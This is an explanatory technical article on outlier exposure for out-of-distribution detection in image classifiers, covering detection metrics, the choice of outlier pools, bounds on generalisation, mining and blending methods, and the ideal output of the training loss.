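# Using unlabelled outlier images to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs in image classifiers

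## Why classifiers misjudge unknown images, and what unlabelled outliers add

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes learned from labelled examples. Images from the same source and classes as those examples are in-distribution (ID), and images from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). Here, an OOD image is one whose class is missing from the training list, unless stated otherwise. OOD detection is the task of picking out OOD images so that a person or a more cautious program can deal with them. One popular approach is to also train the classifier on unlabelled images, called auxiliary outliers, which stand in for the OOD images it may receive later. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave this kind of training its usual name, outlier exposure.

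### A dog among cars and trucks

Suppose a classifier trained to distinguish cars from trucks receives a photograph of a dog. The layers before the last one reduce the pixels to a list of numbers, called the feature. The last layer computes one weighted sum of those numbers for each class. These sums, called logits, are raw scores that can take any value. The dog might get 1.1 for car and 3.2 for truck, perhaps because it is large and stands side-on.

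The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over the known classes. For the dog, $e^{3.2}$ is about 24.5 and $e^{1.1}$ about 3.0, so truck gets 24.5 out of 27.5, or 89%, and car gets the other 11%. The division makes the probabilities sum to one, and the denominator has no term for "something else", so the known classes share all the probability however badly they fit the image. Subtracting 10 from both logits would leave hardly any support for either class, but the output would still be 89% truck. The formula does not test whether the image shows a car or a truck at all. The 89% means that if it does show one of them, the odds are about eight to one that it is a truck.

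The exponential in the softmax adds to the problem because it grows so fast that a small increase in one logit changes the probabilities a lot, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Raising the dog's truck logit from 3.2 to 4.2 increases its truck probability from 89% to 96%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

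### Thresholding the highest probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless built a detector from these same probabilities, and it became the field's standard baseline. It uses each image's highest softmax probability as a detection score, where a higher score means "more like ID", and labels the image OOD if the score falls below a threshold. The method needs no extra training or changes to the network. It can work because images of known classes tend to score even higher than unknown ones, and separating them with a threshold requires only that the scores be in the right order.

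A high threshold throws out good images and a low one lets unknown images in. Two standard metrics deal with this trade-off, and a small invented example is enough to compute both. Let 20 photographs of cars and trucks have these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55

Five OOD images go through the same classifier, the dog among them.

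| OOD image | Score | ID images that score higher | Accepted at threshold 0.62? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | 10 of 20 | yes |
| Bus | 0.78 | 15 of 20 | yes |
| Boat | 0.65 | 18 of 20 | yes |
| Chair | 0.58 | 19 of 20 | no |
| Flower | 0.52 | 20 of 20 | no |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. A lower value is better. Here 95% of the 20 ID images is 19, so the threshold is 0.62 and the detector rejects only one ID image, the vehicle at 0.55. It also accepts three of the five OOD images, which makes FPR95 60%.

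AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. Of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, the ID image scores higher in 10 + 15 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 82, so AUROC is 82%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

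AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the boat's score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, AUROC would rise by one point, to 83%, while FPR95 would drop from 60% to 40%. FPR95 also isn't always comparable between papers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of *ID* images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. On the scores above, that detector would have to catch all five outliers, since four is only 80%, so it would flag everything up to 0.89, including ten of the 20 vehicles, for an FPR95 of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

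The baseline separated real images better than the classifier's 91% confidence on noise might suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD. With handwritten digits as ID and typeface characters as OOD, the AUROC was 85%, although the classifier's average confidence on the characters was 92%. With noise as OOD, the AUROC was 90%, because the classifier was more confident on most real digits than on the noise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline hard to beat.

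However, a low top probability indicates uncertainty about *which* known class applies, and the detector treats it as uncertainty about whether any of them does. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that could fairly carry several labels. Although these images are ID, scores computed from the logits separated them from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. OOD images were also often accepted as ID. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, FPR95 for logit-based scores averaged over 60%.

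### No reason to learn the difference

Li and colleagues argue that the problem starts before any score is computed, in what the network learns. Training changes the network only to reduce its errors on cars and trucks, so it encourages the network to represent a visual property in the feature only if that property helps to tell the two apart. Fur doesn't help, since no training image has any. The dog's fur may therefore leave no trace in the feature, while the properties that do leave one, such as size or outline, may happen to match a truck. If the fur leaves no trace, no formula applied to the logits or probabilities can recover it, because both are computed from the feature.

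Their demonstration used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A detector that measures distance from the known classes in feature space scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. This is not very surprising, since dogs share most of the properties that separate cats from airplanes and trucks.

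An example with only three classes favours the critics. A network may still learn properties it has no reason to learn, and one that has to separate a thousand classes picks up many properties, some of which will also distinguish classes it has never seen. To measure how much of the difference between ID and OOD images reaches the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both, with the correct answer supplied for each image. No real detector has those answers, so they took the classifier's remaining error as a floor for any method that works from the same features. This floor falls slowly with scale, and even for the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, it stayed above 5% on a hard set of unknown ImageNet classes.

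They also found that only a few of a feature's hundreds of dimensions separate a given OOD set from the ID images. When they kept just the most useful directions, the distance-based detector gained over ten points of AUROC on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, and someone who has only ID images cannot tell which to keep.

### What a second pool could supply

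Both problems come from a lack of information, which a second pool of images can partly supply. Suppose training also includes images of dogs, chairs and beaches, with a separate loss that penalises confident answers on them. Detecting fur then becomes useful, because it lets the network lower its confidence on dogs without lowering it on trucks. The pool needs no class labels, because every image in it has the same target. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes auxiliary outliers as a surrogate reference for non-ID data when real OOD images are unavailable during training.

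Images of the unknown classes a classifier will meet in use are nearly always unavailable for training, so the method assumes that cues learned from a pool of unlabelled outliers carry over to classes outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their pool separate from the test outliers, and the baseline's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 still rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Their house-number classifier, whose only training outliers were natural photographs, could also be used to detect emojis.

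Researchers disagree about how much outlier exposure helps. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, attribute much of its success on standard tests to training outliers that overlap with the test outliers in feature space, and found that it struggled on larger benchmarks. Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that the network's outputs still cover only the known classes, so uncertainty about which class fits must still stand in for uncertainty about whether any class fits. This is true of the outputs, but it does not cancel the improvement in the network's features. Li and colleagues themselves found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with unknown classes.

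### A new class or a new look

An image can differ from the training set in its class or in its appearance. In statistics, a property of the input is called a *covariate*, which here means anything measurable about an image, such as its background, texture, resolution, or a feature the network has learned. Wang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of images $X$, without a change in $P(C \mid X)$, the distribution of the class $C$ given the image, and semantic shift as the reverse. Their definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, since a new class normally brings new images with it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) more workably defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training.

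For the car-and-truck classifier, a cartoon truck is a covariate shift, and a dog photographed on the same street by the same camera is a semantic shift. A cartoon dog is both. In most applications the user wants the classifier to flag the dog and still recognise the cartoon truck.

Near OOD images belong to unknown classes that closely resemble the training classes, as a bus resembles a truck. Far OOD images belong to classes with no close resemblance, such as flowers. Usage varies. In the benchmark collection *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the ID set only in class, while far sets also look obviously different. Pictures of clothing count as near OOD for handwritten digits because the backgrounds are alike. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats semantic shift (a change in class) and change in appearance as matters of degree. On graded subsets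 of ImageNet, most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest semantic shift and the largest. They did best when the class changed a lot and the appearance changed little, so changes in appearance interfere with detection that is supposed to depend on class.

### Two meanings of "decorrelate"

Some methods go beyond a penalty on confident answers and try to *decorrelate* something during training. The word covers two different aims.

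Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Optimization*, train a classifier to make the features of ID images statistically independent of the features of outliers. Suppose each ID image is paired with an outlier during training, such as a truck with a dog or a car with a chair. The features are independent if knowing the vehicle's feature doesn't help predict its partner's. Lin and colleagues measure the dependence with a kernel statistic, HSIC, and add it to the loss as a penalty. Independent features can still have similar values, so this penalty alone does not guarantee that ID images and outliers will be far apart in feature space.

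The other aim concerns style, the look of an image apart from its class. Suppose every car and truck in the training set was photographed with a grainy dashboard camera, while every outlier, such as a dog, is a sharp studio photograph. The network can then achieve a low outlier loss by checking for grain, without learning anything about dogs. Decorrelating in this sense means making style uninformative about whether an image is ID or OOD, for instance by including grainy dogs and sharp trucks. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn of this shortcut when the outliers come from a different dataset than the ID images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already criticized common benchmarks for rewarding detectors that tell CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's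 dogs.

A problem related to this second aim is the link between background and class. If waterbirds nearly always appear over water, a bird classifier may rely on the water and confidently mistake a boat on a lake for a waterbird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) documents such errors. Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, break the link by reweighting the training images, and call the result "nuisance-aware" detection.

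The literature has no agreed name for training on unlabelled outliers while decorrelating in either sense or both. For the narrower goal of detecting new classes regardless of style, Yang and colleagues use "semantically coherent" detection, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses "full-spectrum" detection, *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) uses "robust novelty detection", and *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) uses "semantic OOD detection under covariate shifts". These settings overlap but are not identical, and only some involve an outlier pool. The acronym HOOD is also used for two different methods. Lin and colleagues use it for their independence method, while Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing Out-Of-Distribution Examples via Augmenting Content and Style*, use it for a method that separates an image's content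 from its style and does not involve HSIC.

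## Choosing the unlabelled images

To choose images for outlier exposure, researchers usually start from a large general collection and remove the images that overlap with the known classes.

### Where the pool comes from

For their small-image classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs scraped from the web. The two CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of the same collection, so a CIFAR classifier could not use resolution to distinguish the outliers from its training images. For larger images, they used the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes and is now usually called ImageNet-21K. With these outliers, average AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2% for a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at reduced size) and from 66.5% to 90.6% for a scene classifier.

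The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 because it contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures. Many later studies use a cleaned subset called the 300K random images. Others have moved to ImageNet, including Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), who shrank the 1.28 million images of the standard thousand-class version to serve as outliers for CIFAR in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. The OpenOOD benchmark has its own pools, which *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists as Tiny597 for CIFAR and ImageNet-800 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. Two published results for "outlier exposure" may therefore come from models trained on quite different images.

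A pool can also be synthetic, though early attempts did badly. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results as outliers, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new OOD images. They also tried outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data. On CIFAR-10, these raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

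Outliers from newer generators may now work as well as real ones. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports better results on CIFAR-100 than methods that use real outliers, with only as many generated images as there are training images. *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023) reports an average AUROC of 88.0% on CIFAR-100 with outliers made by mixing images, against 71.8% for outlier exposure, but I would not rely on this comparison.

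Hendrycks and colleagues had measured 87.9% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. The baseline may therefore have been weak, although the test sets differ. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure still scored higher, at 98.2% against 97.0%.

### Removing overlap

If the unlabelled pool contains trucks, and trucks are one of the classifier's classes, the outlier loss lowers its confidence on them. A good test score may also reflect only memorisation if the pool contains the test outliers. To address both problems, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from Tiny Images and every image in the thousand-class ImageNet from the larger ImageNet. Tiny Images was collected from the web, however, so it still contains many other photographs of dogs and trucks.

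Class labels allow a stricter rule. In the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, the pool consists of the other 800 classes, so it should contain no known class. Training ignores the labels of those 800 classes, but selecting the images requires them, so this rule cannot be applied to a truly unlabelled pool.

For CIFAR, Yao and colleagues used cropping instead. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR's, and they chose not to use the labels to find these classes. They shrank each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and cut out a random 32 × 32 piece, a quarter of the area, which is unlikely to show a whole object of a known class. The method takes little work but is imperfect, since a crop can still show a recognizable part of an object, such as a dog's fur. Some ID images probably remain in any large pool, and the section on pools that also hold ID images covers methods that allow for them.

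### How many outliers, and how many kinds

A relatively small set of outliers can be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues used about 1% of Tiny Images, but found that 50,000 images, or one per ID image in the CIFAR training sets, worked almost as well. Yao and colleagues put equal numbers of ID images and outliers in each training batch, 128 of each for CIFAR. Their outlier pool is about 25 times the size of the training set, so training uses each outlier only about four times in 100 passes through the ID images.

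Training with a wider variety of outlier images improves detection, up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which takes into account how rare the outliers are, was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Adding further classes barely helped.

Yao and colleagues varied the pool's size and variety separately, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. Detection stayed fairly stable when they cut the pool to a tenth of its size but kept all 1,000 classes. It got markedly worse for every method they tried when they kept the pool at that smaller size and reduced the classes in steps from 1,000 to 100. The experiment that plateaued at 30 classes used a different ID set and pool, which may explain the apparent conflict. As an outlier pool, CIFAR-100 may have too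 little variety for its later classes to add much.

### Why variety should help: the diverseMix bound

Yao and colleagues support these results with a theorem, which they use to justify diverseMix, their method for making a pool more varied. It treats a detector $h$ as a function that outputs 1 for ID and 0 for OOD, and compares it with the correct answers $f$. The training images are a mixture of ID images and auxiliary outliers, and the test images a mixture of ID images and real OOD images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the detector's expected error on the test mixture satisfies

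$$\text{GError}(h) \le \hat\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h,f) + \epsilon(h,h^*_{aux}) + \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}^*_{aux}} \epsilon_{\text{test}}(h',h^*_{ood}) + \mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

The terms, from left to right, are:

- The empirical error, which is the share of training images, ID and outliers together, that $h$ gets wrong.
- The reducible error, which measures how far $h$ is from $h^*_{aux}$, a detector with the lowest possible error on the training mixture. It counts disagreements most where the training and test mixtures differ most, and tends to zero as training succeeds.
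- The distribution shift error. $\mathcal{H}^*_{aux}$ is the set of all detectors that do as well as possible on the training mixture, and $h^*_{ood}$ is a detector that does as well as possible on the test mixture. The term is the largest disagreement on test images between $h^*_{ood}$ and any member of the set.
- The Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the chosen type of network can fit random labels.
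- A sampling term that shrinks as the number of training images $M$ grows. With 100,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$ it is about 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.
- A constant, $\beta$, equal to four times the lowest error that any available detector can reach on the test mixture.

The third term is the penalty for having the wrong outliers. Four classes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, which used an extra output class for outliers, can illustrate it. Keyboard and porcupine were known classes, and cup and skyscraper were outliers. Suppose one detector accepts only keyboards and porcupines, and another rejects only cups and tall buildings. Neither makes a mistake on these four classes, so both belong to $\mathcal{H}^*_{aux}$. If half the test images are ID and the other half show dogs and bicycles, the second detector accepts them all. It therefore disagrees with the ideal detector on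 half the images, which makes the penalty at least 0.5.

Adding dogs to the pool removes the second detector from the set, because it accepts them and so is no longer among the best on the training mixture. Every remaining detector was already in the set, so the worst case cannot be higher than before. The argument that more varied outliers shrink the penalty rests entirely on this.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the upper bound on the error does not rise, not that the error falls. The bound can be far above the real error because the worst case includes detectors that training might never produce. The proof also assumes that neither pool contains ID images and that the more varied pool contains the old one, so it does not show whether to replace 100 classes with 300 different ones.

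Yao and colleagues illustrated the idea with points in a plane instead of images. Three clusters of points served as the known classes, and each outlier class was a cluster further out. Without outliers, the model failed to detect OOD points. With 10 outlier classes, it rejected areas near those outliers but missed others, and with 1,000 it rejected much more of the surrounding space. They show this comparison only in plots, without error rates, so the experiment on CIFAR-100 is better evidence.

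### Training on the worst nearby outliers

Another bound measures the distance between the pool and the real OOD images directly. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. Leaving out terms that shrink as the numbers of ID images and outliers grow, their bound is

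$$R_D(\hat{w}) \le \min_{w}\big(R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\big) + \alpha L_c\, W(D_O, D_A)$$

The left side is the trained network's expected loss on ID images plus $\alpha$ times its expected loss on real OOD images. On the right, $R_I$ and $R_A$ are the expected losses on ID images and auxiliary outliers, and $W(D_O, D_A)$ is the distance between real and auxiliary outliers. $L_c$ is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change as an image changes. A distant pool can therefore do much more harm when the loss changes quickly than when it changes slowly.

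Nobody can compute the pool's distance to unknown images, but training can cover more of the space around the pool. Wang, Fang and colleagues consider every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the pool and train the network on the one with the highest outlier loss. If the real outliers are at distance 5 from the pool and the radius is 2, some distribution within the radius is within 3 of the outliers.

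Searching over all distributions is impossible, so their method, DAL, searches around individual outliers instead:

1. Compute the feature of each outlier in the batch and add a small random shift.
2. Adjust the shift over several steps to raise the outlier loss, with a penalty on large shifts.
3. Tune the strength of that penalty so that the average shift stays near $\rho$.
4. Update the network on the ID images and the shifted outliers.

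On CIFAR, this reduced average FPR95 by 2.0 to 13.5 points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. The radius has to be chosen carefully, because a small one adds little and a large one can reach the features of known classes.

### Should outliers be near the known classes?

Outliers that resemble the known classes should help a classifier learn finer distinctions. To test this, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated near-OOD images with a GAN. They trained it to produce images that look similar to the CIFAR-100 training images but make a group of CIFAR-100 classifiers predict different classes. When they applied the method to ImageNet, it produced unrecognisable images made up of patches of known objects in an odd order.

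They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers using either these images, CIFAR-10, or house numbers (SVHN) as outliers, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used in training. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4 | 85.6 |

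The near outliers also helped with distant OOD images. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 on house numbers, AUROC was 87.0% with the generated images, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 and 81.0% with no outliers. Some of the gain may come from variety rather than nearness, because the generated images derive from 100 classes, whereas CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have ten each.

Hendrycks and colleagues had more mixed results. When they used CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, it hardly improved on their baseline. In another experiment they gave difficult outliers more weight, which improved detection of the hardest OOD images but made detection of noise slightly worse. A pool of only near outliers may therefore leave a classifier worse at detecting other kinds of OOD input.

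### Should they be near the test outliers?

Wang, Vaze and Han compared several pools to test their claim that outlier exposure succeeds when the pool resembles the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and six OOD test sets, average AUROC was 94.4% without outliers, 98.6% with the 300K random images and 97.6% with YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. YFCC15M gave a lower average than the random images despite being 50 times larger. On two of the six test sets, both made of shrunken photographs of scenes, the classifier trained with YFCC15M did worse than the one trained without outliers.

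At larger scale, they tried YFCC15M and Places, a collection of scene photographs. They tested on unknown classes from ImageNet and from three specialised collections, each split into easy and hard classes. AUROC is given in percent, as easy / hard.

| Unknown classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
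| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Places helped a little with ImageNet, and every other result was worse than using no outliers. This makes sense for the birds, because the known and unknown classes are all bird species, and training a network to give low-confidence predictions on kitchens and beaches does not help it detect an unfamiliar bird.

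To measure nearness, Wang, Vaze and Han computed the average distance from each test outlier's feature to its closest neighbours in the pool. Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks, and a second distance measure gave the same pattern. This is a correlation across a few pools that also differ in size and content.

Nearness to the test outliers is probably necessary for large gains, but one of their own results suggests that it does not guarantee them. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and the same six test sets, outlier exposure left average AUROC almost unchanged, at 79.6% against 79.8%. AUROC rose nine points on house numbers and fell eight on a set of shrunken scenes. They probably used the 300K images again, in which case the pool was as near to the test outliers as before, yet the average benefit disappeared.

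Outlier exposure can still work at larger scale. On the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, where the pool consists of the other 800 ImageNet classes, Yao and colleagues found that it cut FPR95 on near OOD images from 70.4% to 59.1%. On far OOD images FPR95 hardly changed, at 55.0% against 54.5%. The pool helped with images of objects similar to its own, as expected under the nearness account.

### Getting more out of a fixed pool

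The network soon learns to handle most of the outliers in a large pool, and further training on these improves it little, so outlier mining selects the more useful ones. ATOM scores a large random sample of outliers with the current network and trains on those that look most like ID images. It also trains on deliberately altered images to make the detector harder to fool. NTOM is the version without that step. POEM keeps a range of plausible boundaries between ID images and outliers, picks one at random, and selects outliers close to it. Picking the boundary at random varies the regions from which outliers are selected, so POEM doesn't keep returning to the same hard images. Because both methods favour outliers that look like ID images, they may select some that really are ID images.

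Other methods alter the images. DivOE perturbs an outlier's pixels to make it harder to distinguish from ID images, much as DAL does with features. MixOE blends an ID image with an outlier and blends their targets in the same proportions. For a classifier of cars and trucks, an image that is 75% truck and 25% dog has a target of 87.5% truck and 12.5% car, because the dog's share is split evenly between the two classes.

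diverseMix blends two outliers, such as a dog and a chair, to make an image that belongs to neither class. It gives more weight to the one that the network currently finds more ID-like. Suppose the dog has a detection score of 12 and the chair a score of 2. With the temperature setting that Yao and colleagues used for CIFAR, which divides scores by 10, the dog's average weight is

$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{0.2}} \approx 0.73$$

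The method draws the weight at random around that average. If it draws 0.75, a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 80 in the chair picture becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 80 = 170. The same weight applies to every pixel, and the network then trains on the blend as an ordinary outlier.

Yao and colleagues compared these methods using the same type of network, a DenseNet, but took some baseline figures from earlier work. The table gives FPR95, in percent, averaged over six test sets.

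| Method | Change to the pool | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | none | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| NTOM | selects hard outliers | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| POEM | selects outliers near sampled boundaries | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| MixOE | blends outliers with ID images | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| DivOE | perturbs outliers | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| diverseMix | blends outliers with each other | 1.9 | 8.5 |

These methods also differ in their loss functions, so the table overstates what diverseMix gains from blending. With diverseMix's loss but no blending, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 16.3%. Blending with weights that didn't depend on the scores reduced it to 12.6%, and blending with score-based weights reduced it to 8.5%. Adding noise to half of the outliers instead of blending raised it from 16.3% to 19.9%, and blanking out parts of them raised it to 19.1%. These changes don't change an image's class, so they add no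 new kinds of outlier.

On the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, blending helped only with far OOD images, where it lowered FPR95 from 55.0% with ordinary outlier exposure to 48.6%. On near OOD images, FPR95 was 59.8% with blending and 59.1% with ordinary outlier exposure. Yao and colleagues speculate that blended images resemble far OOD images more than near ones.

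## Training the classifier's outputs on outliers

Training a classifier on outliers requires a loss that sets a target for its output on them. Outliers have no correct label among the known classes, so the original approach trained the network to give every known class the same probability for each outlier.

### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks and colleagues add one term to the ordinary classification loss:

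$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\ln q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln q_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $q_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for image $x$, $y$ is the correct class of a labelled image, and $K$ is the number of known classes. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is smallest when every class gets $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. For images they used $\lambda = 0.5$, which they chose early on using separate validation outliers so that classification accuracy hardly changed.

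Suppose a classifier of cars, trucks and motorcycles gives a dog the logits (2, 0, 0). The probabilities are about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, and the outlier loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\ln 0.787 + 2\ln 0.1065\big) \approx 1.573$$

The loss is lowest, at $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, when the three probabilities are equal. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $q_k - 1/K$, which gives (0.454, −0.227, −0.227) for car, truck and motorcycle. Gradient descent therefore lowers the car logit and raises the other two. One step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would cut car's lead from 2 to 1.32 and its probability from 79% to 65%. In real training, the step changes the network's weights, so it also affects other images, especially those with features like the dog's.

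The three derivatives sum to zero, so the loss narrows the differences between logits without changing their average. Logits of (12, 10, 10) would give the same loss and gradient.

In most of their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained classifier with this loss for ten passes through the training images. The table gives their FPR95, which reverses the usual convention and is the percentage of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

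| ID set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 |

These results made the method popular, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The outlier images for the first three rows came from Tiny Images, a dataset that has since been withdrawn. The averages for house numbers and CIFAR-10 also include three kinds of synthetic noise, on which the fine-tuned classifiers made almost no errors.

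### The ideal output

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output at each image has a simple formula. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID images and outliers at $x$, meaning roughly how common such images are in each source, and let $p(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ if $x$ is an ID image. The contribution of $x$ to the expected loss is

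$$-\sum_k a_k \ln q_k(x), \qquad a_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

The probabilities $q_k$ must sum to one. Minimising under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, gives $a_k/q_k = \mu$ for every class, so each $q_k$ is proportional to $a_k$. The $a_k$ sum to $p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{out}}$, and therefore

$$q_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

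Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result and split it into two parts. Let $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x) / (p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x))$, which is the probability that $x$ is an ID image in a mixture with $\lambda$ outliers for every ID image. The highest probability is then

$$\max_k q_k^*(x) = \frac{1}{K} + r(x)\Big[\max_k p(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big]$$

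With three classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal confidence for an image that could belong to only one class is 96% if such images are eight times as dense among ID images as among outliers. It is 78% if the densities are equal and 47% if outliers are eight times as dense. An ideal classifier trained without outliers would give 100% confidence in all three cases. Training with outliers makes confidence depend on the density ratio, which is much closer to what detection requires. Changing $\lambda$ changes these percentages but not their order, so it doesn't affect how well an ideal detector separates images whose classes are equally clear.

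However, the weight of each image in the loss is $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the classifier's output has almost no effect on the loss where both densities are close to zero. For example, if the in-distribution data are street photographs and the outliers are pictures of dogs and chairs, chest X-rays are practically absent from both. The classifier's confidence on a chest X-ray then depends on how the network extrapolates from its training images.

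Uniform random noise would formally close the gap, because it has the same positive density everywhere. But Bitterwolf and colleagues show that $r$ then ranks images in the same order as $p_{\text{in}}$, and estimated image density is a poor detection score. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10, it gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, resulting in an AUROC of 15.8%. Fine-tuning the model on real outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%. A broad pool of natural images leaves gaps, but it covers the region where most difficult inputs lie.

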